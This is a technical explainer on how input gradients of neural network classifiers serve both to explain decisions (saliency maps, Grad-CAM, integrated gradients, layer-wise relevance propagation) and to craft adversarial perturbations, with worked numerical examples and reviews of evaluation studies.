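# Gradient-based explanation and attack methods for neural network classifiers

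## The gradient of a classifier and its two uses

Gradient-based methods can explain a machine learning classifier's decisions or cause it to make mistakes. Both uses start from the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input. This derivative contains one number for each input feature (for an image, each pixel value), giving the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labeled a photograph "dog" can look for the pixels with the largest derivatives. To make the classifier mislabel the photograph, an attacker can use the same derivatives to change the pixels in the direction that lowers the "dog" output fastest.

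For deep networks, both uses date from 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to make a picture of the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. That year, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two other groups independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool classifiers.

### From input to class score to loss

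A neural network classifier takes an input x, a vector of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as

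f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where W stands for weights, b for biases, φ for the nonlinear function and m for the number of layers. The formula covers the convolutional networks common in image recognition as well, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication once one rearranges the image into columns. The last layer returns one number per class, the class score (also "logit"), and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

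Most classifiers then turn the scores S into probabilities with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). This never changes which class ranks highest, but it changes the gradient. The probability of "dog" can go up because the "dog" score rose or because the "cat" score fell. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score when they generated images typical of a class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

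The loss measures how wrong the output is for a given label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

### Backpropagation to the input

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, so it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation finds all of these in one backward sweep through the network, using the chain rule. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, works through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units with ReLU and a single output z, and a sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into p, the probability of class 1. At each step one multiplies the derivative that arrives from the later part of the network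 by the derivative of the local operation:

1. The loss and the sigmoid together give ∂L/∂z = p − y, where y is the correct label, 0 or 1.
2. For each hidden unit, multiply p − y by the weight that connects the unit to z.
3. At the ReLU, keep the derivative where the ReLU's input was positive and set it to zero elsewhere.
4. The first layer is a matrix product, Y = XW, of inputs X and weights W. The derivative with respect to the weights is Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), and the derivative with respect to the inputs is (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ.

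Ordinary training doesn't use the derivative with respect to the inputs, because the inputs are fixed data. For this reason, the backward sweep in lecture slides from Georgia Tech ends at the input layer. Getting the input gradient takes one more matrix multiplication. This requires little computation, since a backward step takes about as much as one evaluation of the function, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh.

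*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes training as a search for weights that minimise the loss, and an attack as a search for changes to the input that maximise the loss while the weights stay fixed. An explanation changes neither the weights nor the input.

Explanations usually take the gradient of a class score and attacks often take the gradient of the loss, but the two gradients are closely related. In the small network above, the loss gradient is the gradient of z times the number p − y, so the two vectors lie along the same line. With more classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is Σ_c P_c∇S_c − ∇S_y, which combines the score gradients of all the classes. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes the similar point that the direction of an attack depends on the score gradients of both the true class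 and the rival class.

### Norms and the largest first-order change

Close to a given input, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line. If g is the gradient at x and δ is a small change to the input, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The linear approximation given by the gradient is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the weight vector at every input. For a deep network, the approximation gets worse with distance from the input where the gradient was computed.

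An attacker has to keep δ small, or a person would no longer give the changed input its original label. The perturbation budget ε sets the limit, and a norm says what "small" means. Three norms are in common use:

- ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the changes.
- ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

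The rule ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. None of these norms accurately models human vision. Mądry and colleagues point out that small rotations and shifts of an image are also natural perturbations, and norm budgets do not capture them.

To first order, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can increase the function by at most ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁. Each term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, so all the terms can reach their maximum together. Reversing the sign of every δᵢ gives a decrease of the same size.

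The general rule uses the dual norm. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, define it as ‖g‖⋆ = sup g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, which is the largest dot product with g that a perturbation of size at most one can have. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They add that higher-order terms could in principle dominate for finite perturbations, but the first-order term dominated in their experiments.

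### A four-input example

Take a classifier with four inputs and the score

s(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0·x₄ − 2.

With two classes, a single number s is enough. It is the score of class A minus the score of class B, and the classifier predicts A when s is positive. At x = (1, 1, 1, 1), s = 3 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.5, so the prediction is A. The gradient of s is (3, −1, 0.5, 0).

Someone who wants an explanation ranks the inputs by the absolute values of their derivatives, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first input matters most and the fourth not at all. Simonyan and colleagues use a linear score like this one to motivate saliency maps, which rank the pixels of an image by the size of the gradient. They also interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to move the score a lot, which is close to how an attacker would describe it. Even in this linear example, the gradient measures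 sensitivity, which matches each input's contribution to the score only because every input equals 1. If x₁ were 0, its derivative would still be 3, but its term in the sum would be 0.

An attacker can use the same gradient to change the prediction, here with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. To lower the score, the attacker decreases x₁ and x₃ by 0.2, increases x₂ by 0.2 and leaves x₄ unchanged. The new input is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1), and its score is 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0 − 2 = −0.4. The score has fallen by 0.9, which is 0.2 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm of 4.5, and the prediction is now B. Any budget above 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, would have changed the prediction.

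Other norms lead to other attacks on the same gradient:

| Limit on δ | Best attack at ε = 0.2 | Norm of the gradient | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move each useful input by 0.2 | ℓ1: 4.5 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| ℓ2 | move along the gradient, reversed | ℓ2: about 3.2 | −0.64 | −0.14 |
| ℓ1 | spend everything on x₁ | ℓ∞: 3 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The attacker can change the input more in some rows than in others. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on four inputs permits a total change of 0.8, four times what the ℓ1 budget allows, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale ε with the number of inputs before comparing norms.

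A plain saliency map and an ℓ∞ attack both start from the same gradient vector but use different parts of it. The saliency map shows the absolute values of the derivatives. The attack uses only their signs, so it moves x₃ as far as x₁, although x₃ matters a sixth as much. The fast gradient sign method applies this step to the loss of a deep network. Raw input gradients sometimes serve as saliency maps and, according to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), are "*exactly* what many attacks use".

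Unlike the score, the loss curves, so the first-order formula only approximates its change. If A is the correct label, the attack lowers its sigmoid probability from 0.62 to 0.40 and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.47 to 0.91. The formula predicts a rise of 0.34, but the actual rise is 0.44.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.2. The score then changes by ±0.6 ± 0.2 ± 0.1, which averages zero over all the combinations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, state that the expected dot product of any fixed vector with zero-mean noise is zero. With only four inputs, two of the eight distinct combinations still flip the decision. With many inputs of similar weight, the noise mostly cancels. For 10,000 inputs with weights of equal size, the chosen signs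 move the score about 100 times as far as typical random signs.

### Who can compute the gradient

Backpropagation needs the network's weights. A developer who draws saliency maps for their own model has them, and so does a white-box attacker. NIST defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. This is a strong assumption, and researchers study such attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

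Black-box attackers can still estimate a gradient. In the four-input example, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.53, so the slope is 3, and five queries are enough to estimate all four derivatives. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same procedure would take more than 150,000 queries. Better search methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST, and some work even when the system returns only a label. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute its gradients and try the resulting inputs on the real target.

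### When the slope misleads

The linear example works because the gradient is the same at every input. In a deep network the gradient can vary between inputs, which raises a question for each of its two uses.

The local gradient can be a misleading account of a classifier's decision. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation would rate the input as irrelevant, even though the input alone raised the output to 1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes around x = 2, but it is a poor explanation of why the output is 1 instead of 0.

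Removing a harmful slope sometimes makes a classifier safer. For example, if we replace the four-input score with x₁ + 0.5x₃ − 1, the score at (1, 1, 1, 1) is still 0.5, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient falls from 4.5 to 1.5. The attack with ε = 0.2 then lowers the score only to 0.2, so the prediction doesn't change. However, the classifier now ignores x₂, which may have carried real information.

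The function from Nielsen and colleagues shows how the same idea can fail. Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever f(x) is above 0.5, and an attacker starts at x = 1.1. The gradient there is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Yet an attacker allowed to change x by up to 0.7 could reach x = 0.4, where the output is 0.4 and the class changes. Researchers call it gradient masking when gradients are flat, missing or misleading in this way but inputs that fool the classifier still exist nearby. Several published defences relied on gradient masking, and NIST describes how attackers bypassed them by substituting an approximate gradient during the backward sweep.

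## Saliency maps that rank pixels by the gradient

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers some years before they applied the idea to deep networks. The usual methods at the time ranked features by how much they improved accuracy across a whole data set, which did not explain why a particular input got its label. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining each decision with the gradient of a class probability, which they called an explanation vector.

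### Explanation vectors

Suppose a classifier has two classes and outputs p(x), the probability of the positive class. The explanation vector at an input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀.

With two classes, slightly increasing a feature that has a positive gradient entry makes the positive class more probable. With more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so slightly increasing a feature with a positive entry makes the predicted class less probable.

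Some classifiers don't output a probability that can be differentiated. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns only the most common label among the closest training examples. A support vector machine (SVM) returns a decision value, but with the usual bell-shaped kernel this value falls to zero far from the training data, so its gradient there can point towards the wrong class.

For these cases Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth stand-in that imitates the classifier. They label the training points with the classifier g itself and place a Gaussian bump k of width σ on each point. The estimated probability of class c at x is the share of the total bump height that comes from points of class c:

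p̂(c | x) = Σ_{i: g(xᵢ) = c} k(x − xᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x − xᵢ)

The stand-in for the classifier g is a Parzen window estimate. Its width σ is the one that minimizes the number of test points on which the stand-in disagrees with g. The explanation vector is the gradient of the stand-in. Because the stand-in is built only from the classifier's labels, two classifiers that agree on every label get the same explanation, even if they work differently inside.

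The first test used the Iris data set, which has four petal and sepal measurements for each of 150 flowers. A nearest-neighbour classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species with four mistakes on 50 test flowers. The explanation vectors depended mostly on petal length and width. Their direction, which a single ranking of features would not show, was opposite for the two other species because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than versicolor and *Iris virginica* has larger ones.

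An SVM classified 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits as twos or eights, and its stand-in gave a different label on 2% of the test images. Baehrens and colleagues moved each digit along its explanation vector in equal steps. Some twos turned into eights as the missing strokes filled in, though several eights never became twos. An attacker moves an input across the decision boundary in much the same way, but the changes here were large enough to see.

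Chemistry gave the strongest evidence because chemists already knew much of the right answer. The task was to predict which of 6,512 compounds cause mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. The classifier, a Gaussian process, outputs a probability directly, so its gradient could be computed without a substitute model. Baehrens and colleagues ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while the tenth, which very few compounds contain, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to counteract the harmful ones had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

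A group of atoms called an epoxide usually makes a molecule mutagenic, but not if the molecule is a steroid. The gradients also reflected this exception. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the gradient for that group was positive for almost all non-steroids and just below zero for almost all steroids.

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails where the gradient is zero. If a class occupies a cluster between two clusters of another class, its probability peaks in the middle, where the explanation vector is zero. Second derivatives can still show which feature matters there, but not a direction, because moving either way would change the class. Where the probability is flat, second derivatives give no information either. Integrated gradients, a later method, handles flat regions by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

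### The class saliency map

A deep network needs no stand-in, because backpropagation gives its input gradient directly. Simonyan and colleagues turn that gradient into a picture for an image I₀ and a class c as follows:

1. Near I₀, replace the class score by its linear approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion), S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b.
2. Find w, the derivative of S_c with respect to the image at I₀, with one backward pass.
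3. Each pixel of a colour image now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest magnitude, M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over the colours.
4. Draw M as an image.

A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7. The sign is lost, so a viewer can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

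As in their images of typical classes, they used the class score and not the probability. The gradient of a softmax probability is

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k), where k runs over all classes.

The gradient of the probability P_c mixes in the gradients of every rival class and shrinks towards zero as P_c approaches 1. It isn't wrong, but it answers a different question from the gradient of the class score. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and criticizes most saliency maps for not making clear which question they answer. The score gradient suits the first question, while the probability gradient is closer to the second.

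Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate the object in an image. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's. A colour segmentation algorithm then outlined the object, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with full supervision. The saliency method used a network trained only on image labels, yet its error was lower than the 50.0% of the same group's fully supervised entry from the year before.

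The localisation result shows that the gradient carries information about where an object is. It is weaker evidence that the map explains the classifier's decision, because the colour segmentation also helped locate the object. Also, if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation should highlight the water instead of the boat.

### Guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

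Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Researchers have developed several methods to produce cleaner maps.

One approach changes the backward pass. An earlier visualisation technique, the deconvolutional network, runs a network's layers in reverse to find the input pattern that activates a chosen unit. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, as Wang and colleagues explain, combines the two rules. Take three ReLUs whose inputs in the forward pass were 2, −1 and 3, and suppose the signals −4, 5 and 1 arrive from the later layers:

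| Method | Keeps a signal if | Signals passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | the ReLU's input was positive | −4, 0, 1 |
| Deconvolutional network | the signal itself is positive | 0, 5, 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0, 0, 1 |

Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Wang and colleagues add that the method, like the deconvolutional network, cannot identify features that count against the class.

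SmoothGrad keeps the true gradient and averages it over noisy copies of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

E_sg(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ), with each gᵢ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²),

where E is the explanation method, here the plain gradient. With many copies, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the score function, so slopes that exist only at a single point cancel out. The cost is N backward passes instead of one. For a linear classifier SmoothGrad changes nothing, since every copy has the same gradient.

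Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many channels, each a small grid Aᵏ that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight for the channel, and then adds up the weighted grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

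The ReLU removes cells that count against the class. The resulting map is a smooth blob instead of scattered dots, partly because a much coarser grid is stretched to cover the image. To recover fine detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A cleaner saliency map may be no more accurate, and the correct map is usually unknown. Adebayo and colleagues showed how to reject some methods without it. In their first test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. If the map stays the same after every layer is randomized, it can't depend on what the network learned.

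In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. They argued that if an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after someone had assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the attributions lost all relation to the originals almost at once. Someone looking only at the map could have taken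 it for a valid explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which uses no classifier but produces very similar pictures. They show how this can happen in a network with a single 3-by-3 filter. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the filter has learned.

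Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results of these tests depended partly on the choice of images. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both be right to highlight it. They built tasks where the pixels that matter differ from those an untrained network's map would highlight. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a network with random weights and only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

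Binder and colleagues also prove that the structural similarity index, a common measure of similarity between maps, is very low for maps of unrelated noise. A method that returned random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score, and the noisiness of plain gradients may have helped them pass.

The other problem is the order of randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still extract the same features as before. If these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, and some similarity between the two maps is correct. In a different test, Binder and colleagues covered patches of the image with blurred copies and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes substantially better than the plain gradient did.

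These objections make the tests a poor way to rank methods, and passing them means little if noise can pass. The failure of guided backpropagation is harder to dismiss. Its maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, so the argument about intact lower layers can't explain it. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might explain it, but only for images where the object is the obvious thing to highlight.

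### Hiding the highlighted pixels

Most recent evaluations change the image instead of the network. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least salient and records the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

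Grad-CAM often does well on deletion and insertion tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a Grad-CAM deletion score of 0.081 over 200 test images, compared with 0.211 when pixels were removed in random order. Grad-CAM's insertion score was 0.888, compared with 0.605 for random order.

The outcome can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of saliency map on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. When they painted image patches black, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, a procedure called attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They think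 this is probably because black patches look so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they appear.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage also came from its focus on one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, the score worsened to 0.475. Their classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers. Elisha and colleagues worked with ten methods and three data sets. They tried several replacements, including blur and noise, and found consistent trends. The problem may therefore be worse for some kinds of images or networks than for others.

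Methods that search for important regions by trial and error do better on these tests than maps from a single backward pass. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the answer's probability most, had an insertion score of 0.9305, compared with 0.7652 for LLaVA-CAM, a class activation method for such models. LLaVA-CAM's deletion score was 0.7736, about the same as its insertion score. A random order would also give roughly equal insertion and deletion scores if both tests hide regions in the same way.

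The comparison favours the search because the search directly maximises nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures. The search also needs about 4,000 model evaluations per image. Still, the gap means the activation map missed regions that the answer depended on.

### Studies with people

Even a faithful map may not help the person looking at it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then tried to predict its output for seven new images. Some saw explanations while studying and some saw none. A control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye in a picture, computed without the classifier. This group predicted less accurately than participants who saw no map, so a plausible but uninformative map can do harm.

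Many studies only collect people's opinions of a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for instance, 65 graduate students rated whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether the maps made them trust it. Such ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a map without learning anything about the classifier from it.

Evidence from medicine shows this gap between opinion and performance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Most of the evidence is weak, though. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias.

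The better studies found little benefit from heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the classifier's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of it became worse. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients, and they did not change their diagnoses.

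In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, each first without a Grad-CAM map and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but seeing the images a second time could account for some or all of the gain.

Heatmaps also seem to give little protection against a classifier's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which hand-made heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. Their review also includes a randomised study of 118 people, mostly without medical expertise, who saw either heatmaps or an altered version of the image that the classifier would label differently. Those who saw the altered images reported better understanding and more trust. Baehrens and colleagues had explained digits similarly, by redrawing a two until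 it became an eight.

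## Attribution that divides the score among neurons and inputs

A saliency map shows how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, but someone who asks for an explanation often wants to know how much of the score each pixel accounts for. The two differ for the flat function from Nielsen and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

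Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already used this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that the plain gradient fails a basic requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should receive a nonzero attribution.

A common first improvement, called gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. For a linear classifier this gives the terms wᵢxᵢ, which add up to the score apart from the constant. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider this a good explanation of a linear classifier. The attributions depend on the input as well as the weights, and their signs separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. But at x = 2 the flat function still gets an attribution of 2 ×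 0 = 0, so multiplying by the input doesn't recover the missing cause.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, assigns feature i the value

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along a straight line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. For the flat function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1.

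A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. The flat function gets 0.8 with five points and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The right value is known in advance because integrated gradients have a property called completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is what gives the size and the sign of an attribution their meaning. The method also satisfies several other axioms:

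- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers differ.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote.
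- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the function, and have the same values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide a project's cost among its users. Under this theorem, only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity together. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry.

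Alternatives to integrated gradients average over several paths from the baseline to the input. The best known, the Shapley value, switches features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the computation it requires, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! possible orders.

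Integrated gradients exposed faults in some networks. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

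### The choice of a baseline

An attribution from integrated gradients is relative to a baseline. For the flat function at x = 2, the baselines −1, 0 and 1 give attributions of 2, 1 and 0. All three are correct, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret the number.

The usual baseline for images is a black image. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero at every black pixel, so black parts of an object get no attribution even if the classifier depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that users can read the attributions as shares of the input's score. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal, because an attacker could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly to make its "elephant" score zero, and attributions measured from that image would include traces of the microscope. Random noise meets this condition as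 well as a black image does, so the condition does not determine which of them to use.

### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Another family of methods uses the network's internal structure. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the class score starts at the output as a quantity called relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, until all of it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer:

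f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ_p R_p

where j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below and p over the pixels.

Conservation alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method that assigned the whole score to the first pixel would conserve it perfectly. The quality of an explanation depends on the rule each neuron uses to divide its relevance.

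The basic rule follows the forward pass. Neuron i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, which adds up everything it receives, plus its bias, to get zⱼ. Neuron i then gets back the same proportion of relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

If a bias contributed to zⱼ, it keeps a share, and the inputs receive slightly more or less than the full amount.

In a network of ReLUs, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. The relevance of an active neuron can be written as its output times a factor, Rⱼ = xⱼcⱼ. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ, and the rule becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ. Backpropagation computes the derivative with the same sum, Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ. The basic rule therefore also fails on the flat function, where the bias receives the whole score and x receives nothing.

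The rule is also numerically unstable when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.9, its sum is 0.1, and the two inputs get 50 and −49 times its relevance. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and combines the results with weights α and β.

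Bach and colleagues tested the basic rule on handwritten digits. Part of the evidence for a 4 was the blank space at the top, where a 9 would have a closing stroke. The rule multiplies by xᵢ, so a pixel with value zero gets no relevance. They had coded blank pixels as −1 and ink as 1 so that both could count as evidence. LRP needs no explicit baseline, but with this rule zero acts as a baseline. When they turned the most relevant blank pixels into ink, the score of the correct digit fell quickly, which confirms that the network used the blank areas.

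### One small expansion per neuron

The rules of LRP began as heuristics. Montavon and colleagues gave them a mathematical basis in the first-order Taylor expansion. If the expansion starts from a root point x̃, where the score is zero, its terms divide up the score:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x̃

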